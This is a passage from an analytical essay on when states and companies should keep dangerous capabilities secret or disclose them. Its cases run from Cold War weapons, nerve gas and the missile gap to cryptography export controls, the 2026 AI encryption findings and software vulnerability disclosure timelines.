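By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of this ability, and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines even if it knew why it needed them. A former official told the researchers that the aim was to show the Soviets that "the mountain" of American military and industrial strength was too high to climb.

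That confidence was partly misplaced. Cote's history of submarine hunting dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s, just when American officials were relying on the Soviet Union's difficulty in building them. The theory can still explain the officials' choice, because it depends on what they expected, but it does not show that they chose well. A state that misjudges its rival in this way can lose a capability by revealing it.

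Two shorter cases also fit the theory. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. Green and Long note that the United States had other sources of intelligence, and that the Soviet air defence forces would have found it expensive to change their codes and procedures. The United States kept quiet about Canopy Wing, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet military communications, which the Soviet Union could have countered fairly easily. The evidence for Canopy Wing is thinner because it comes from East German intelligence.

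Suppose a state would lose L in a war, and a secret weapon would reduce that loss by M, beyond what its other weapons could do. If the chance of war is w while the weapon stays secret, the expected loss is w(L − M). If the state reveals the weapon, the chance of war becomes v, and the rival has a chance c of fixing the weakness the weapon exploits before the war. The expected loss is then v(L − (1 − c)M), and revealing the weapon is better if this is less than w(L − M).

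Suppose a war would mean a loss of 100 (L), the chance of war is 10 percent if the state keeps its weapon secret (w), and the rival is certain to fix its weakness once the weapon is revealed (c = 1). If the weapon is worth 20 in a war, the state should reveal it when doing so brings the chance of war below 8 percent. If the weapon is worth 60 because nothing else can do its job, the threshold falls to 4 percent. If the rival has only an even chance of fixing its weakness, the thresholds rise to 8.9 and 5.7 percent. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the example shows that giving up a useful weapon can be worthwhile for a fairly small reduction in the risk of war.

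The gain from disclosure also has to last, and Long points out that a rival might back down in a crisis, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He therefore thinks disclosure is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu see more use for it in crises. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, they argue that it can replace military action, make brinkmanship less risky, or compensate for weakness on the battlefield. Long's objection applies less where the crisis ends in a settlement that the rival cannot easily reopen.

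The calculation leaves out the chance that others will copy the weapon. Allison and Herzog raised this risk in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long about how revealing a capability can spread the technology. The copier may be someone other than the state the disclosure was meant to deter. The objection is weak when B, the time needed to build the weapon after learning the secret, is long, as it is for large development projects. China first flew a stealth fighter in 2011, more than twenty years after the United States unveiled the F-117. The objection is strong for software, because someone who learns how an attack works may be able to reuse it within days.

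*Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020) suggests that a state can reduce both risks by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union know that stealth worked while feeding it misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth, according to Green and Long. However, a rival may not believe a claim without proof, and a convincing demonstration can reveal how the weapon works.

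### Soviet germs and Israeli bombs

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Before then, the weapons could hardly deter an attack, because Western leaders did not know what they would face.

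The Soviet Union had little choice about secrecy, since announcing the weapons would have meant admitting that it had broken the treaty. Soviet planners may also have wanted the weapons mainly for use in a war, in which case secrecy served its purpose. But decades of work by tens of thousands of people gave the Soviet Union almost no deterrence. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so there was not even an American biological arsenal to deter, although some Soviet officials believed that one still existed.

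Israel's nuclear arsenal is also undeclared, but other governments have long assumed that it exists. Israel probably had a usable bomb by 1967. Its leaders say only that it will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Outside experts commonly estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads. Israel has thus let its rivals know roughly what they face, while hiding exactly how many warheads it has, how they are designed and when it would use them.

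This partial disclosure does Israel little military harm, because knowing about a nuclear weapon does not help neighbouring states much in countering it. An official announcement would add some certainty, but it would also pressure other governments in the region to seek their own bombs and the United States to react.

It is hard to tell how much Israel's nuclear arsenal deters. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, but mainly to recover land that Israel had captured in 1967. Fear of nuclear retaliation may have limited their aims, though Egypt also had a simpler reason not to advance far: its army would have left the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles. In 1991 Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel but put no chemical weapons on them, though it had some. Israel's arsenal may have deterred it, but so may the threat of American retaliation. The Iranian attacks of 2024 and 2025 also show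 that the arsenal does not prevent attacks with conventional explosives, though it may have prevented worse ones.

### Why Germany did not use nerve gas

A German chemist working on insecticides discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the Second World War but never used it in battle. The Allies had no comparable weapon. In 1943, British experts dismissed a captured German chemist's description of tabun, and the Allies understood what Germany had only when they captured shells in April 1945.

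Germany may have refrained from using nerve agents because its leaders thought the Allies had them too. In May 1943 Hitler reportedly asked Otto Ambros, a manager at the chemical company IG Farben, whether the Allies had the nerve agent tabun. Ambros said they probably did, because related compounds had appeared in published research and patents. German experts also reportedly noticed that American journals had stopped discussing certain chemicals and concluded that the Allies were hiding work on nerve agents. The usual explanation for the silence is that the United States was restricting information about the insecticide DDT.

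This would be the same inference Flerov made, except that this time it was wrong. The evidence for this account is weak. Ambros described the conversation at Nuremberg, where he was on trial and had a strong reason to present himself as the man who talked Hitler out of using gas. The story about the journals also seems to rest on post-war recollections, so it can't show how much the silence influenced any decision.

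Germany had better-documented reasons for restraint. Each side knew the other had large stocks of older gases such as mustard gas. In May 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and in June 1943 Roosevelt promised full retaliation for any Axis gas attack. By then Allied bombers could reach most German cities. The German army also depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas, and it was short of rubber for masks. Earlier in the war, gas would have slowed Germany's own advancing troops.

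Other countries' behaviour suggests that the threat of retaliation matters. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, and neither had much reason to fear retaliation in kind. Japan largely refrained from using gas against American forces, which could have retaliated with it.

The nerve agent tabun did not help Germany deter the Allies, because they did not know about it. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on German cities. They advised against the attacks, partly because Germany might retaliate, but they had only familiar gases in mind. Revealing tabun would have given them a much stronger reason to refuse. It would also have given the Allies a reason to develop nerve agents and better protection of their own.

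### Races against rivals who were not running

Secrecy can also hide weakness, and a rival who cannot see it may prepare for a much greater threat. Some of the Americans who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany was ahead. By common estimates, Germany spent about $2 million on its uranium research, a thousandth of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The American project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving Los Alamos because the original reason for the work no longer applied.

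German secrecy only partly caused this mistake. The Americans mostly reasoned from what good German physicists ought to be able to do, and with so much at stake they had reason to assume the worst.

Soviet secrecy mattered much more in the "missile gap", the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was building far more ICBMs than the United States. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. American agencies had almost no sources who could say how many missiles followed. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents, gives the agencies' main forecast, approved in February 1960, alongside the numbers that analysts later established.

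| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast | US Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. But the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the Soviet Union was waiting for a better one.

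Some evidence suggested that the forecasts were too high. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find them. The Air Force replied that American spying was missing the evidence. It also stood to gain from higher estimates, since its share of the defence budget depended partly on them. In a later forecast, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200.

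Satellites largely settled the argument over how many long-range missile launchers the Soviet Union had. The first successful spy satellite flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights over it. The agencies' figures still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125 in the summer of 1961, according to a memorandum that the State Department later published. In September they agreed on 10 to 25, with only the Air Force dissenting at about 50, in an estimate reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Good photographs also allowed the analysts to forecast well. The same document predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91.

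By then the United States had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for nuclear attack, and it was well ahead in ICBMs. Mahnken suggests that a state can sometimes strengthen deterrence by hinting at weapons it may not have. Khrushchev's bluff is a warning against this, because it encouraged the American build-up that left him further behind. In October 1961 an American official publicly made clear that Washington knew it was ahead. The next year Khrushchev sent Cuba medium-range missiles, which he had in large numbers. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for the shortage of ICBMs.

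### Attacks that deterrence cannot prevent

Even a well-known weapon deters only someone who is deciding whether to attack. No threat of retaliation could have prevented the accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Deterrence can also make some accidents more dangerous, because forces that are ready to retaliate quickly can react to a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to recognise that the report was wrong.

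Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, a government scientist, who killed himself before prosecutors charged him. If a government could take that long to identify the state behind a biological attack, the attacker might reasonably expect to escape retaliation, and a hasty response might hit the wrong country.

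A threat of punishment works poorly against people who expect to lose everything anyway. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader predicted the end of the world, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed 13 people. The sect had learned that the police were about to raid it and apparently hoped the attack would disrupt the raid, so the prospect of punishment seems to have hastened the attack. Masks, vaccines and software patches work regardless of what an attacker fears, and they reduce the harm even when nobody knows who caused it.

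## Government limits on civilian research, from the hydrogen bomb article to AI code-breaking

Governments have much less control over dangerous knowledge when it comes from a journalist, a university laboratory or a company than when it comes from their own weapons programmes, because civilians usually want to publish and may live in another country. Governments have tried to stop them with court orders, secrecy orders, export rules and requests for cooperation.

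### The hydrogen bomb article

Under the 1946 "born secret" rule, nuclear weapons information is secret from the start, even when it comes from someone who has never seen a government document. In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, set out to explain the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. He read public reports, toured weapons plants with official permission, and questioned people in the industry. He wanted to show that secrecy mainly kept voters out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Department of Energy officials who saw the draft said it contained secret data and offered to help rewrite it, but the editors refused.

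In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the article. American courts almost never block publication in advance, and eight years earlier the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren accepted that Morland had not written a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with a large industry could build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He wrote that wrongly blocking the article would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

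The lawsuit prompted other people to look for the secret. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found related reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a Californian programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison paper printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

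The government had delayed the article by about six months. Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs, and no public evidence shows that the article helped a sixth. The delay left nobody unprotected, because no defence depended on Morland's article. But by going to court, officials told foreign readers that his account was worth suppressing. No appeal court has ruled on the born secret rule, so nobody knows whether it would survive a constitutional challenge.

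### The influenza papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the roughly 580 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The US government funded both projects.

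In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel advising the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the general conclusions and leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. The board could not compel the journals, but their editors were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers who needed them.

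Nobody found a workable way to share a restricted version with only selected scientists and health officials. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries. Export law exempts basic research that is open to everyone, so a restricted version might have needed licences. Reviewers and colleagues already had copies, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

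In late March 2012 the board reconsidered revised versions of both papers. It backed Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Its members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than they had thought, and that the details might help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in viruses from infected birds. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, after the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence.

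The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year. During the delay, most of the health agencies watching for the virus could not get the details, including those in countries where H5N1 was common in poultry. Nobody built a new defence in that time, though officials wrote new rules for reviewing such research. Flu researchers also voluntarily stopped these experiments for a year from January 2012.

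From 2014 to 2017 the American government tried to intervene before the research was done, by halting its funding for certain experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. Withholding funding can prevent an experiment, whereas censorship can only limit who learns the result, but it cannot stop laboratories that do not need the government's money.

### Britain's secret invention

Governments have tried to control civilian research in cryptography, the science of codes, for longer than in any other field. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which a courier might carry. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second in 1974. GCHQ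 kept all three results secret.

In Cocks's method, the person receiving messages publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a different key for decrypting. For example, the recipient might pick two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publish their product, 33, together with another number, 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33, and the remainder is the original number, 4.

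The 7 is the private key. The recipient used the two primes to calculate it, choosing 7 because 3 × 7 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but real keys use primes more than 300 digits long, and nobody has published a fast way to recover them from their product. The method's security depends on that difficulty. If someone finds a shortcut, every system that uses the method becomes weaker at once, and the only remedy is to replace the method.

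Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery, although others had found the method within four. GCHQ made little use of its lead, partly because computers were then too slow. Few civilians lost much protection in that time either, since hardly anyone yet sent private messages by computer.

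One secret that did last was a cipher attack that the NSA knew by 1974. It stayed out of print for about sixteen years, partly because an IBM team that had also found it kept quiet at the agency's request. IBM had designed its own cipher to resist the attack, and that cipher became a US standard, so its users were protected from the attack without knowing why. Designers elsewhere had no warning of it, and in the 1980s Japanese engineers produced a fast cipher called FEAL, which researchers later broke using the same attack.

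### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The NSA had little warning that universities would take up cryptography. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break arms export law. Rivest and his colleagues had promised a copy of their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, but they delayed the mailing for several months while lawyers checked whether this was legal. Hellman presented his students' work himself because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor could better withstand prosecution.

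In April 1978 the Patent Office issued two secrecy orders, using a power that had kept thousands of wartime inventions secret. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device. The other went to Carl Nicolai and three fellow inventors in Seattle, who had built an inexpensive scrambler for telephone and radio conversations. The inventors could go to prison for describing their own inventions. After protests from the university and the press, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the Seattle order in October. The orders delayed the inventions by a few months, during which the scrambler's intended customers had to keep talking without its protection.

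Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, decided to ask for cooperation instead. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that authors send papers to the agency before publication and consider its objections, with no penalty for refusing. Davida, a committee member, dissented. The agency asked for few changes, and the arrangement had little visible effect on what academics published.

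One person could easily defeat such requests. In 1989 the NSA objected to the publication of a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who worked at Xerox. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### Export limits

Export rules affected far more people than secrecy orders did, because they applied to products. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon of war, and from 1992 companies could easily get permission to export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in its export version. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version by trying keys for eight days on about 120 borrowed computers. At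 that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken more than 1,400 years.

Determined users could avoid the limits. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Researchers led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States by 1999. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its limits.

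The export rules delayed strong encryption in ordinary products through most of the 1990s. This mainly exposed foreign customers of American software, along with some Americans whose suppliers sold one weak version everywhere. Criminals and foreign governments who cared about security could get stronger encryption. Some of the harm outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers, and about a third of secure websites, use the old export-strength keys.

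Officials also tried to build government access into encryption. Castro (2026) recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in 1993, with the government keeping copies of the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip, and the administration eventually abandoned it. In 2013, leaked documents showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a standard for generating keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, then withdrew that standard. Many cryptographers have distrusted the NSA's advice ever since.

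### What the AI companies found in 2026

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks between the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had begun by the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

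On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum encryption standards. NIST has approved these standards to resist future quantum computers, and they are meant to replace the encryption that the unpublished findings concern. One paper described a quantum attack on certain lattices. Otto (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards. The attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

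On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a White House office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The NSA listed older methods to remove but did not call them broken. Eight technology companies endorsed a faster move the same day.

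People confused the two sets of findings almost at once, and Matishak and Martin could not tell which set the agencies meant. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI cleared this up in a joint statement on 5 December. They wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and had nothing to do with the lattice papers or NIST's new standards. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

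The next day Reuters, in a report carried as The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, described the pause in more detail, citing two unnamed sources. Anthropic had held off such work since October and Google had all but stopped in November. OpenAI had paused as well. The NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules:

- people doing sensitive AI work on cryptography would need government security clearances;
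- the NSA would see significant findings first;
- companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments have rarely required clearances for theoretical science outside nuclear weapons research.

The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026), and that it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies. DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause. By that day, Anthropic had banned customers from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used encryption.

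### Can the secret outlast the change of encryption?

Changing encryption takes years because it is built into browsers, bank cards, satellites and factory equipment. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method used in digital signatures. The main browsers stopped accepting it for websites only in 2017, the year a team first exploited the weakness in practice. NIST has given government systems until the end of 2030 to drop it. The post-quantum standards took eight years, from NIST's call for proposals in 2016 to publication in 2024.

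The table gives the chance that the secret outlasts each changeover, calculated as exp(−rD) using the Defense Science Board's two guesses for the average life of a secret, five years and one year. Each period runs from December 2026 to the deadline, taken as the end of the year.

| Who switches | Finished by | Chance, if secrets last five years on average | Chance, if they last one year |
|---|---|---|---|
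| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | mid-2027 | 90 percent | 61 percent |
| Google, under its earlier target | 2029 | 55 percent | 5 percent |
| Most important US government systems, encryption keys | 2030 | 45 percent | 2 percent |
| The same systems, digital signatures | 2031 | 37 percent | under 1 percent |
| Remaining US agency systems | 2035 | 17 percent | almost zero |

The government dates come from Matishak and Martin's description of a June 2026 executive order. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, instead reads the order as moving the general deadline from 2035 to 2030. Even if Otto is right, the government would have less than an even chance of finishing in time.

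The history of cryptography would support the longer average, since Cocks's method stayed exclusive for under four years and IBM's attack for about sixteen. But few people outside government studied codes in the 1970s. In 2026 two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether they were the same ones. Any other laboratory with equally capable models could presumably find weaknesses too, and keeping the American results secret would not slow it down.

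Part of the secret is also already out, because other laboratories know that AI can find some weakness in encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, studied which methods the NSA wanted operators to remove. He inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack that ordinary computers could run against common elliptic curves, an alternative to RSA that protects much of the internet. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. Officials could hardly tell people what to replace without indicating where the weakness might be.

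Secrecy has better odds of working if an attack needs enormous computing power. A thief who steals the method may still be unable to use it for some time, so the secret may not have to last for the whole changeover.

The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Under a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, messages are at risk if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years a message must stay private, y is the number of years until its sender switches to new encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. A hospital that switches in three years and must protect records for ten needs the old encryption to hold for thirteen. With an average secret life of five years, the chance of that is 7 percent. Digital signatures are easier to protect, because a forgery is useful only while somebody still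 accepts the old method.

### Should the research stop as well?

The case for withholding the methods is strong. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, but users of an encryption method with broken mathematics have to switch to a new one, and publication would expose everyone who had not yet done so. New encryption also can't protect messages that spies have already copied. Keeping the attack secret is the only protection for those messages, even if it only delays when someone reads them.

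VandeHei reports that officials fear China could steal the research. This gives them another argument for pausing the research itself, because every new result gives a thief more to take. A pause is also easier to arrange than it was in the 1970s, when Inman had to persuade mathematicians at many universities, because a few companies now own the most capable models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports government control and said the government should decide "who sees what when".

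Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, accepts the first argument and rejects the second. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she welcomes careful disclosure when defenders need time but opposes slowing discovery, because mathematical discoveries will not stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would also give them less reason to trust its replacement. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but other cryptographers who share her view have no obvious stake. Blaze (2026), who found the flaw in the Clipper chip, wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers".

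Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, objects more to how little officials have told the public. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he complains that NIST named no algorithms and apparently did not address the private findings. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so everyone else relies on hints. He fears a rushed changeover that costs more and takes important systems offline. He wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. He also thinks that telling AI companies to stop their research is unwise and won't work.

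More openness would make the change safer, but the secret might not last as long. Naming the affected methods would let a hospital or a bank decide what to replace first, and it would probably add little risk, since Valsorda and others have already guessed at them. Publishing the attack would add much more risk. The government could therefore address much of Soghoian's complaint by naming the methods while keeping the attack secret.

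The argument for a long pause is weaker, because a pause delays only those who would steal the research. If a foreign laboratory is close behind, a long pause would keep American companies from learning what that laboratory is about to discover. A short pause while the companies tighten security is easier to defend, especially if small teams continue the work, as the NSA reportedly proposed.

Giving the NSA the proposed first look could also delay repairs, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and can gain from a weakness that stays unrepaired. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can say. It did push for replacement within months in this case. A rule that gave NIST the findings at the same time would reduce the NSA's temptation to wait.

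Limits on customers affect people who had no part in the discoveries. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, warns that such limits could strangle academic research and give the NSA a victory it has sought for half a century. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence so far. Anthropic expects its safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions with its Opus models, though those sessions could still include much of the world's cryptography research. The company concedes that it may block some legitimate work, including the design of new encryption and parts of number theory. Its limits also cover attacks on the post-quantum standards, so outside researchers can no longer use Claude to look for flaws in the encryption that organisations are now hurrying to adopt.

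## Short-term secrecy while defences are built

Ordinary software vulnerabilities are much quicker to repair than broken encryption, so they only need to be kept from attackers until someone has written a patch and users have installed it. Computer security has more practice with this kind of short-term secrecy than any other field, and in 2026 AI companies began applying it to whole models.

### The 90-day deadline

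Someone who finds a vulnerability usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers and keeps it secret while they write a patch, but only up to a deadline. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder usually publishes after 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

The deadline exists because secrecy also reduces the pressure on the maintainer to fix the flaw. In the 1990s researchers complained that companies ignored private reports for months, and some began publishing flaws at once to force a repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, popularised the 90-day compromise from 2014. It generally publishes on the deadline even if no patch exists, so a company can't prolong the secrecy by doing nothing.

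A patch reveals much of the secret, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI has made this faster. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows vulnerability that was already public. Secrecy therefore protects the maintainer's work on a patch much better than it protects users, who mostly install the patch after its release.

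### The flaw the NSA lost

Intelligence agencies also find vulnerabilities, and can use them to spy until someone fixes them. The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in November 2017, to decide whether to report each one or keep it secret. Officials from about ten agencies weigh how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. Each year they reconsider the flaws they have kept secret. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including ten that it had kept secret in earlier years, but did not say how many it still held.

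The best-known failure of this kind of secrecy began in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. On 12 May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

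Windows users had 59 days between the patch and the attack, and for the first month the tool was not public. Microsoft wrote the patch in less time than that, but many hospitals needed longer to install it. In June another program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw and caused billions of dollars of damage, although the patch was over three months old. D, the time a defence takes, has to include installation, which can be the longest part for old computers in busy hospitals. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, far fewer vulnerable computers would have been left in 2017, but the agency would have lost a tool it evidently valued.

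### Finding the same flaw twice

The NSA's secret was stolen, but a secret flaw can also get out because someone else finds it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often that happens. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 flaws from a private research group and estimated that outsiders find and publish 5.7 percent of such a collection in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, phones and other popular software, and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 percent. Many people search popular browsers for flaws, often for a reward, which probably explains part of the difference.

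These rates determine r in exp(−rD). A 15 percent chance of rediscovery in a year means an 85 percent chance of none, and exp(−0.16) is about 0.85, so r is about 0.16 per year. The table gives the chance that nobody else has found a flaw after 90 days and after three years, first at the 2017 rates and then with r ten times as high.

| Estimate from 2017 | r | 90 days | Three years | 90 days, tenfold r | Three years, tenfold r |
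|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7 percent a year | 0.06 | 99 percent | 84 percent | 87 percent | 17 percent |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, 15 percent | 0.16 | 96 percent | 61 percent | 67 percent | under 1 percent |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, 20 percent | 0.22 | 95 percent | 51 percent | 58 percent | under 1 percent |

At the 2017 rates, a finder who waited 90 days took little risk, and a spy agency that kept a flaw secret for three years had at least an even chance of still being the only one who knew about it. The tenfold increase is illustrative, based on several companies that told Anthropic in 2026 that AI had helped them find bugs more than ten times as fast. If attackers and other researchers sped up as much, r might rise by a similar factor.

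Even a small chance of rediscovery matters to someone who keeps many flaws secret. A company that keeps 1,000 flaws secret for 90 days should expect other people to find about 40 of them if r is 0.16, and about 330 if r is 1.6. Not every rediscovery does harm, since the second finder may also report the flaw.

There are no good figures yet for r in 2026, but some signs suggest it has risen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. A higher r weakens the case for keeping flaws for espionage, because the agency is less likely to be the only one who knows about them, while its own country stays exposed. A higher r is also a reason to shorten the 90-day deadline, though this only helps if maintainers can meet the shorter one.

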